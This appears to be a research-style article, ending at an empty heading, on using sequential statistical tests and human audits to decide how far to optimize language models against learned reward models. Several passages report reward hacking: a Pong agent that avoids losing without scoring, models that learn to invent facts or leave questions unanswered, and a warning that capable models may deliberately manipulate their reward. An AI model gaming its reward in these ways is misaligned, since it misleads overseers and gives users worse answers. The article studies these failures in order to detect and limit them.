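# Sequential testing for deciding how hard to optimize a learned reward

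## Raising optimization pressure on a learned reward as a decision

A learned reward is a model, trained on records of what people preferred, that scores another model's outputs. Developers then adjust or filter that second model so that its outputs score highly. The method is common in training chatbots, where most people can pick the better of two answers but nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Because the score measures quality imperfectly, raising it can improve the answers at first and later make them worse, so developers have to decide how far to raise it. Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for decisions like this, in which evidence arrives in batches, one may act after any batch, and one wants to limit how often one acts wrongly. No single published work seems to apply it fully to learned rewards. The relevant ideas are split between research on reward models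 and the methods of clinical trials.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual recipe, which the team used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to shift the imitating model towards outputs with a high predicted reward. The model before this last step is called the base policy, where "policy" means a model seen as a rule for producing outputs.

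The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two options have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. The predictions depend only on gaps between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

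The score is only a proxy, partly because it depends on whose judgements the reward model is trained on. InstructGPT's reward reflects the judgements of 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and Ouyang and colleagues state that these are not "human values" in any broad sense. Annotators also disagree with each other. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement at 60 to 75%. The reward model also learns from a limited sample. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models to score summaries of Reddit posts and found that they were biased towards length. When people had edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the larger reward model scored the edit higher less than two thirds of the time, while about three quarters of human judgements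 favoured it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how optimizing a reward with such a bias yields needlessly long answers that score well but help less.

Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimized model gets higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what users want. Computing the learned reward on held-out prompts will therefore not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires an audit, a fresh measurement of true reward (the quality actually wanted) on the optimized model's outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly calls for held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests on the final system, however high its reward.

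### Measuring the pressure

The simplest way to optimize a learned reward is best-of-n: draw n answers from the base policy and keep the one with the highest score. Nothing in the model changes. Reinforcement learning does change the model, usually through an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), and developers subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the base policy:

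R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the base policy. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from π₀.

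Optimization pressure means how far optimization has moved the model from the base policy, and KL divergence is the usual yardstick. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the phrase in this sense, for what a cap on KL divergence constrains. For best-of-n there is a widely used formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 4.55 nats for n = 256. Each further nat requires multiplying n by roughly 2.7. Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, after using some 700 GPU-hours to generate and score answers to 1,000 prompts.

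*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence and gives a two-answer example of how large the gap can be. Suppose the base policy gives a good and a bad answer with equal probability. Best-of-n then gives the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence is 0.46 nats at n = 4 and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when each individual answer is improbable, as in long free text, and poor for yes-or-no questions. A larger n still means more pressure, so the levels stay in the same order.

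Comparisons of optimization pressure between methods are less reliable. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated best-of-n and PPO policies about equally good when the two had the same average learned reward, even though the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the base policy. A series of pressure levels should therefore use a single method.

A rising score is not evidence that optimization pressure is improving the answers. Suppose we sample n answers from the base policy, keep the one with the highest score, and compare its score with that of one fresh draw from the same policy. The fresh draw has the highest score of the n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1), so the kept answer wins with probability up to n/(n + 1), the upper bound that Beirami and colleagues prove. At n = 4 this is 80%, even if the scores are random numbers.

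Developers already set optimization pressure according to how far they trust the reward. For example, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training recipes, usually set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.05 but lowered it to 0.0325 with larger reward models, up to 70 billion parameters, because those runs benefited from a weaker penalty. Aouad and colleagues go further and derive that the KL budget should grow logarithmically with the number of comparisons used to train the reward, so doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.69 nats. This growth rate depends on how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and it is not enough to decide whether a particular model at 3 nats should go to 4.

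### Why one check at the start is not enough

Validating a reward model once, on comparisons between base-policy outputs, does not establish how well it will fit the outputs that optimization produces. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the parameters that best approximate human preferences on base outputs are generally not the best ones once training changes the distribution of outputs. The two sets of parameters are guaranteed to match only at the first update. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, this gap persists even with unlimited labels on base outputs.

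*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which a policy chooses among a handful of outputs, and one of the learned rewards overrates two bad outputs that are initially rare. As the policy is optimized against this reward, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 as the bad outputs become common. A validation sample from the base policy would contain very few of the bad outputs, so it would barely reveal the reward's errors on them.

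Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the video game Pong when they gathered feedback only at the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played endless rallies.

Evidence from language models is a little harder to interpret. In the summarization work, the larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs from the supervised policy and 62.3% of pairs from the optimized one. The reward model may have become less accurate, or the optimized pairs may have been harder to tell apart, since the labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, the latter with a standard error of almost six points. In either case, the 69.7% figure can't be assumed to hold for the optimized policy.

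The KL penalty slows the drift but doesn't show where the reward stops being reliable. To find that point, someone has to check the new outputs.

### Three actions and two errors

Suppose a developer fixes a series of levels in advance, say best-of-n with n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. At each level there are audits in hand and three things to do. The developer can advance to the next level, hold and gather more audits, or retreat to a lower level. Before looking at any data, the developer writes down the condition for advancing, for instance that people prefer the next level's answers to the current ones more often than not. Two of the possible outcomes are mistakes:

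| | The condition does not hold | The condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer raises pressure** | False advance (type I error) | Correct advance |
| **Developer does not raise pressure** | Correct hold | False hold (type II error) |

A false advance replaces a better model with a worse one while the score keeps improving, so the procedure limits false advances most strictly. A false hold misses an available gain. Holding isn't always cautious, because if the current level is already past the point where true reward peaks, holding keeps the damage and the right action is to retreat. Retreating with best-of-n only requires drawing fewer answers, but after reinforcement learning it requires a saved copy of the earlier model.

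### A small audit

Suppose the developer is deciding whether to go from n = 4 to n = 16. For each of 100 different prompts, a judge sees one answer from each level, in random order and without labels, and picks the better one. The null hypothesis is that the judge picks the n = 16 answer with probability at most one half, and the developer may advance only if the data reject it.

The developer decides to advance if the n = 16 answer wins at least 59 times. If the two levels are equally good, chance produces 59 or more wins 4.4% of the time. This is the test's error probability, the highest rate at which it can lead to a false advance. Its power is the probability of advancing when the condition holds, which depends on the size of the improvement. If judges truly prefer the higher level 60% of the time, the power is 62%, and the developer wrongly holds in the other 38% of cases. If they prefer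 it 70% of the time, the power is 99%. With only 20 prompts and a threshold of 15 wins, the power at a 70% preference falls to 42%. These figures are calculated from the binomial distribution, assuming independent judgements, and are not taken from a published audit.

If the higher optimization level wins 55 out of 100 comparisons, it could still be better, because a true win rate of 60% often produces counts that low. It makes sense to stay at the current level and collect more comparisons.

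Judgements cost money, and the developer may not want to wait for all 100. An interim look is an analysis of the evidence so far, after which the developer may stop. A stopping rule, set beforehand, specifies which results end the data collection. One such rule is to stop at 59 wins, which is enough to advance, or at 42 losses, which makes 59 wins impossible. Every decision is the same as with the full 100, so the error probability stays at 4.4%, and with a true preference of 70% the audit ends after about 84 pairs on average. Stopping as soon as the count looks convincing would raise the rate of false advances, because each look is another chance to be misled by luck.

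Drug regulators face the same temptation. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns drug rules across countries, released a draft guideline on adaptive trials (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*). *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Bretz, Rantell and Koch) quotes the guideline's definition, which allows a trial to change in response to interim analysis only through "prospectively planned modifications".

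### Pressure, exposure and successive updates

Developers raise more than one thing step by step, and the same test means something different for each.

To raise optimization pressure, a developer optimizes the same base policy harder against the same learned reward. The outputs change at every level of pressure, so audit results from a lower level apply to a different model. The developer can raise the pressure and audit the outputs before any user sees an answer.

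Exposure is the share of users or tasks that a deployed model reaches. If a company raises exposure from 1% of users to 10%, the model stays the same, but the users and their requests change, and evidence now comes from real use. The company can withdraw the model, but it cannot undo its effects on users it has already reached.

In each successive update, developers collect new comparisons on the current model's outputs, train a new reward model and optimize against it. Ouyang and colleagues note that this cycle can go on continuously, so there may not be a fixed number of optimization levels among which to divide a permitted error. Retraining the reward model does help. Ackermann and colleagues retrained theirs between stages of optimization, using only the old comparisons, reweighted to resemble the current policy's outputs. In one summarization setting, the win rate against reference summaries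 rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model.

But a new reward model is also a proxy with its own errors. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the full cycle, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains had diminished after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was robust. Policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from overoptimization in the early rounds, so in a series of updates, a false advance can keep reducing quality even after the developer replaces the reward that caused it.

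## How true reward changes as optimization pressure rises

Finding where true reward peaks requires measuring it at many levels of optimization pressure, and paying people to judge answers at every level is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a large reward model. Much later work uses the same design.

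They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its score as the true reward. Researchers call this a gold reward model. It is usually much larger than the models under study because, as Coste and colleagues explain, real preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture. They used the gold scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized a language model against each smaller reward model, using best-of-n and PPO, and computed the gold score along the way. They set the base policy's average gold score to 0 and the standard deviation of gold scores to 1, so a true reward of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the base policy's average.

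The experiment includes error from the small reward models differing from the gold model, but not error from people choosing answers that only look right. A reward model trained on human labels has both kinds of error.

### Two fitted curves

The team measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n, average true reward closely followed

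R(d) = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b come from fitting the curve to data. Roughly, a sets how steeply true reward climbs at first, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gains. True reward peaks where the slope is zero, which is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

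Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Their reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the base policy, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also works for methods that train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of true reward, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

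Fitting the curve at low pressure to calculate where to stop is much more realistic for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats, and underestimating b by 10% moves the predicted peak to 4.9. With the same coefficients, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at 403 nats, and the same 10% error moves the predicted peak to 981. Real fits for the two methods have different coefficients, but the reinforcement-learning peak still depends exponentially on a/b, which magnifies small errors in that ratio.

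The coefficients varied smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, coefficient a hardly changed and b fell as the reward model grew. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same rise or fall in true reward, which is another reason to use only one method across a series of optimization levels. A KL penalty did not improve the true reward available at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

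Why does true reward fall at all? Suppose the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Among answers with a given learned reward, the average true reward then rises in proportion to it, by the fraction

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the score is real. Selecting for noise wastes optimization pressure but never makes the answers worse. True reward falls only if errors grow in the direction optimization pushes. For example, a reward model biased towards length keeps favouring longer answers after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to such errors.

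The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results from only a handful could suggest almost any curve. For example, on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one best-of-10 answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the selected answer was a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was a pothole, which scored 0.55.

### A five-level example

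This example uses the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.25, at five levels, with n quadrupling from each level to the next. The coefficients are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward | Change from the level before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.639 | +0.639 (from the base policy) |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.896 | +0.257 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.988 | +0.092 |
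| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.996 | +0.0075 |
| 1024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.953 | −0.043 |

True reward peaks at exactly 1 when d = 2. This corresponds to n of about 147, which falls between two of the levels. Of the five levels, n = 256 gives the highest true reward, though it is slightly past the peak.

The formula can also be written as R = 1 − 0.25(d − 2)², so the loss grows with the square of the distance from the peak at d = 2. Going from n = 64 to n = 256 gains almost nothing, and going from 256 to 1,024 loses only 0.043. If true reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale and the gap between two policies is the same for every prompt, people would prefer the n = 4 answer to the base policy's answer 65% of the time. They would prefer n = 256 to n = 64 only 50.2% of the time, and n = 1,024 to n = 256 48.9% of the time.

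### How much data a nat of pressure needs

In Gao's experiment more comparisons led to higher true reward, once there were more than about 2,000 of them, but the coefficients followed no clean rule as the data grew. Aouad and colleagues derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

In the model, the possible answers have independent true rewards, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of these answers is suitable. The developer learns about the true rewards only through the M comparisons, and the base policy picks answers without regard to reward. The proof then bounds the gain in two ways.

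One cap comes from the KL budget. For any policy within K nats of the base policy and any positive number t, a standard inequality for KL divergence gives

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and minimizing the right side over t gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). This is the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw at low pressure.

The number of comparisons sets the other cap. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the remaining answers, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the developer picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which beats the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

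The smaller cap sets the limit, so once K passes roughly log(2pM), the KL budget allows more pressure than the data can support. The useful KL budget therefore grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, and each further nat takes e, or about 2.7, times as many. Even this may be optimistic, because the strategy used to prove that gains of this order are achievable needs more data. It compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers and picks the top-ranked suitable one. The number of ranked answers grows only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so each further nat takes e², or about 7.4, times the data.

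The team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true reward each reward model reached. For the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

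The fit is good evidence that peak true reward grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A straight line in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variance in the same setting, and it fitted the smallest model slightly better when labels were noisy. With noise-free labels, the square root had a statistically clear advantage for the two larger models. All labels came from the gold model, and the team selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training policies. The "e times the data" rule is therefore a reasonable planning figure for best-of-n, but only a guess for reinforcement learning with human labels.

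In the theory, true reward also never falls as optimization pressure rises. The construction defines the learned reward as the average true reward given the data, so raising it can't lower true reward, and the curve flattens once the data run out. Trained reward models don't have this guarantee.

### When true reward levels off

A flat stretch does turn up in practice. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models against learned rewards built on the same two families, for 600 steps with a KL penalty. The average of two larger reward models served as true reward. They use "rent", a term from economics, for learned reward that true reward does not back, and they define

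capture index = 1 − (gain in true reward) / (gain in learned reward),

with both rewards in standard deviations. An index of 0 means that the whole gain is real, 1 means that none of it is, and anything above 1 means that true reward has fallen.

At the end of training, the index (the share of the gain that was rent) was between 0.41 and 0.66 in the four combinations of policy and reward model. But true reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the learned reward kept climbing. The index covers the whole run, so it understates the share of rent late in training. In that run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to only 0.39 at step 600, although nearly all the learned reward gained after step 370 was rent.

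Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. This is plausible, since Gao and colleagues trained mostly without one and saw clear falls, but the only direct evidence is weak. It comes from an exploratory run with a looser penalty, in which true reward fell by 0.067, well within the range of 0.00 to 0.10 that Wang and colleagues report overall. Their best-of-n tests showed no fall up to n = 256. That does not rule out a peak, since true reward in the five-level example has already peaked by n = 256 but is only 0.004 below its maximum.

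The average can stay flat while the answers change a lot. When Wang and colleagues asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, the models trained against the Qwen reward made up details 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% before training. The models trained against the Llama reward instead left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

Training reward models on more data reduced rent. At n = 64, the average capture index was 0.42 for models trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000.

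### Rare answers with enormous scores

Everything so far assumes that the reward model's errors are moderate in size. They could instead be heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high learned reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, with no more true reward than the base policy.

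When errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average learned reward with little KL divergence by very occasionally producing an extreme answer. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the base policy, and a new policy differs only in that one answer in 1,000 is drawn from those with errors above 10,000. These rare answers add at least 10 to the average learned reward, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e^−t instead, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats. A KL budget therefore prevents this sort of policy only when the tails are light.

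If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true reward rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores, on text so improbable that using the best string 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails. Light tails alone aren't enough for safety, since true reward does fall in Gao's curves. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on true quality, with the largest errors occurring on bad answers.

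The theorem concerns the absence of any gain and does not show a sudden drop, but a rare exploit could cause such a drop. Suppose one base-policy answer in 10,000 contains a trick that outscores everything else. Best-of-n returns the trick whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens 0.6% of the time at n = 64, 2.5% at n = 256, 34% at n = 4,096 and 81% at n = 16,384. The rise from 2.5% to 81% takes about 4 nats. Gao and colleagues also mention earlier work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that found abrupt transitions in some reinforcement-learning environments. They warn that their own curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

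### Accuracy on a fixed test set

A reward model's accuracy on a standard set of comparisons is a weak guide to where true reward peaks. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. For each of the 90 pairs, they compared the learned reward's accuracy with the share of the attainable improvement achieved by optimizing it. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. True reward could change very differently under reward models with similar accuracy. With one gold model, it hardly fell as optimization pressure rose, while with another it fell for nearly every learned reward.

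Drawing the test answers from the model to be optimized did not reliably help. When Wen and colleagues tried this, the correlation rose slightly for PPO and fell for best-of-n. Using more answers per prompt worked better. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the quality of optimized policies.

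Gao and colleagues did find weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well. But their reward models shared an architecture and a gold model, and differed only in size and amount of data. Wang's Qwen and Llama reward models came from different families and were both 79.8% accurate, yet one led to invented facts and the other to unanswered questions. Accuracy is therefore most useful for choosing between similar reward models.

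### What the shapes mean for a tester

Near a smooth peak, neighbouring levels are almost equally good, so mistakes lose little true reward and are hard to detect. In the five-level example, a developer who wrongly advances from 256 to 1,024 loses 0.043. Continuing to 4,096 would lose another 0.077, and the next fourfold step another 0.101, so it is important to catch the decline within a step or two. Earlier audits help because the gains shrink steadily on the way up. After gains of 0.639, 0.257 and 0.092, a developer should expect little from the next step.

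On a plateau, the next level of optimization is no better than the current one, so the null hypothesis of a test for improvement is true at every step. Each test is another chance to advance by mistake, and the rising learned reward makes advancing look attractive. Relaxing the condition to "not noticeably worse" doesn't help, because every level on a true plateau satisfies it and the developer would keep going. Average true reward also doesn't show whether the model has started inventing facts, so the audit needs separate measurements of the behaviours that matter.

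An abrupt drop in true reward is the hardest case to detect because a curve fitted to results from lower optimization levels will not predict it. Only an audit of the new level can reveal the drop. Smaller steps limit how far that level can be past the point where the drop starts. Averages over a small sample are also unreliable for detecting rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, an audit of 100 answers has only a 9.5% chance of including at least one. Auditing the highest-scoring answers is a better way to find exploits.

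*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis of best-of-n and related methods by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which true reward can also fall from the start, or fall first and rise later. In the last case, a developer who stops at the first failed test will miss the later gain. To reach it, the developer would have to knowingly pass through worse models before any audit had shown a recovery.

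## Stating what has to be shown before pressure is raised

Before an audit can test whether a learned reward is "trustworthy enough", the developer has to turn that phrase into a claim about true reward that data could contradict. The table gives four candidates. R is average true reward, h is the rate of a specified harm, such as inventing facts, and c is the highest rate of that harm the developer will accept. M is the noninferiority margin, the largest loss of true reward the test allows.

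| Condition for advancing | Null hypothesis that the data must reject |
|---|---|
| Improvement on the current level | R(next) ≤ R(current) |
| At most a small loss from the current level | R(next) ≤ R(current) − M |
| At most a small loss from the base policy | R(next) ≤ R(base) − M |
| Harm below a ceiling | h(next) ≥ c |

Each null hypothesis describes a situation in which the developer should not advance. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants more pressure, and an audit too small to be conclusive leads to a hold. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares robot controllers using the "skeptical" null that the new controller is no better than the old one. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) tests updates to medical software against the null that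 the update is not acceptable.

The improvement condition requires evidence of a gain, while the two margin conditions require only evidence that any loss is smaller than M. The comparison with the base policy is by far the easiest to pass. In the five-level example, true reward stays above the base policy's until 16 nats, or n of about 24 million. About a dozen comparisons would usually show that n = 1,024 beats the base policy, even though that level of optimization is well past the peak. This condition therefore guards against falling below the base policy, but it can't be used to decide when to stop.

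The harm ceiling supplements the other conditions, since average true reward can stay flat while a model starts inventing facts. The closest concept in medicine is "non-inferior safety", which the European Medicines Agency describes in a draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The aim is to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by too much compared with an alternative. A harm ceiling is stricter in one respect, because it does not rise when the comparator gets worse.

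The developer also has to say whether the claim is about a frozen model or the procedure that trained it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between testing the two in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. An audit of one model trained by reinforcement learning does not cover a new model produced by rerunning the training with a different random seed.

### Failing to find harm

A developer could reverse the burden of proof and advance unless the audit finds a statistically significant loss. Suppose the audit uses 25 pairs of answers, each pair containing one answer from each level, and the differences in true reward have a standard deviation of 1. With a one-sided error of 0.025, the test would miss a real loss of 0.2 in 83% of audits. A smaller audit would miss it even more often, so this rule gives developers who want to advance a reason to collect less data.

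If those 25 pairs show an average difference of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval still runs from −0.39 to 0.39, so the audit hasn't ruled out a large harm. With a margin of 0.1, the developer may advance only if the whole interval lies above −0.1.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) shows that each of the two findings can occur without the other. In one hypothetical trial, the new drug does exactly as well as the old one, but the interval is too wide to show noninferiority. In another, the new drug is clearly worse, but the whole interval lies within the margin, so the trial does show noninferiority. A large audit can produce the second result too. With 10,000 pairs and an average loss of 0.05, the interval runs from −0.07 to −0.03, so the harm is significant but also shown to be below 0.1.

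The gap is just as wide for rare harms. If 100 answers contain no invented facts, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, again with an error of 0.025, the developer needs 368 answers with no invented facts. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass that test only 69% of the time. Checking 555 answers and allowing one with invented facts raises this to 89%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,700 answers with no invented facts.

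Another weakness of margin tests is that careless work makes them easier to pass. If judges are inattentive, the two levels look more alike than they are, so a test for improvement will probably fail but a margin test may pass, as *Through the looking glass* explains for clinical trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if only 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring noninferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8 and 10%. Similarly, if a fifth of the scores in an audit are unrelated to the answers, a true loss of 0.1 shows up as 0.08. With 1,050 pairs and a margin of 0.1, false advances then rise from 2.5% to about 9.5%.

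Researchers can check a clinical trial's sensitivity by including a placebo group, but this is often unethical when a proven treatment exists. Audits of language models rarely have this problem. The developer can mix in answers from the base policy, and if the judges can't distinguish them from the much better answers produced at the current optimization level, the audit can't support a claim of "no worse".

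### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Some prompts are harder than others. If each level answers different prompts, one may look better because it drew the easier set. Giving both levels the same prompts removes most of this noise. For scores A and B on the same prompt,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If both variances are 1 and the correlation between the scores is 0.5, the difference has variance 1. With separate prompts, the variance would be 2 and the audit would need twice as many scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares the two designs on human judgements and finds that separate samples raise the variance in nearly all cases.

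Pairing is easy to get wrong when planning an audit. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake with sample-size calculators. Users apply the correction for pairing to the variance of one model's scores instead of the variance of the difference, and so get half the sample size they need.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing helps across many model evaluations. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models is about 6 percentage points without pairing and 4 with it. Pairing and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to 1 or 2 points, because much of the noise left after pairing comes from variation in a model's answers to the same problem.

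Averaging is less attractive when people do the scoring. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives how many prompts are needed when each model answers every prompt K times. The number is proportional to

ω² + σ²/K,

where ω² is the variance, across prompts, of the true difference between the models, and σ² is the variance from resampling their answers. The number of judgements is K times larger and so proportional to Kω² + σ², which never falls as K grows. A developer who pays per judgement and has plenty of prompts should therefore use each prompt once.

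Best-of-n can reduce the judging further. For the step from 16 to 64, the developer can draw 64 answers and use the first 16 for the lower level. A quarter of the time, the best of the 64 is among those 16, so both levels return the same answer and nobody has to judge that pair. If the other pairs vary as much as before, the audit needs about a quarter fewer pairs and people judge only three quarters of those, which cuts the judging by roughly 44%.

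### How many pairs an improvement takes

Let Δ be the true gain from advancing, and suppose the paired differences have standard deviation 1. The average of n differences then has standard error 1/√n. Write z_α for the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. To keep the false-advance rate at α when the true gain is zero, the developer advances only if the average exceeds z_α/√n. To keep the false-hold rate at β when the gain is Δ, this threshold must lie z_β/√n below Δ. Adding the two distances gives Δ = (z_α + z_β)/√n, and so

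n = (z_α + z_β)² / Δ².

Miller gives the two-sided version. A one-sided error of 0.025, the usual standard in drug trials, and a power of 0.9 give z_α = 1.96, z_β = 1.28 and n of about 10.5/Δ². For a margin test, Δ + M replaces Δ because the null hypothesis ends at −M. The next table applies both formulas to the five-level example. Its pair counts are calculated from an illustrative curve, not taken from a published audit.

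| Step in n | True change | Pairs needed to show a gain | Pairs needed to show that any loss is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 | +0.257 | 160 | 110 |
| 16 to 64 | +0.092 | 1,240 | 520 |
| 64 to 256 | +0.0075 | 190,000 | 3,200 |
| 256 to 1,024 | −0.043 | no number is enough | 217,000 |

Detecting the loss between 256 and 1,024, with a test in the opposite direction, takes about 5,700 pairs.

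These counts are on the low side because the formula assumes that judges give graded scores and that the average is normally distributed. If true reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale and judges only pick the better answer, small gains take roughly four times as many comparisons. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that doesn't assume normality. At the same error rates it is 23.6/Δ² pairs, more than twice the formula's count even when the differences are as spread out as possible.

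### What to require near the peak

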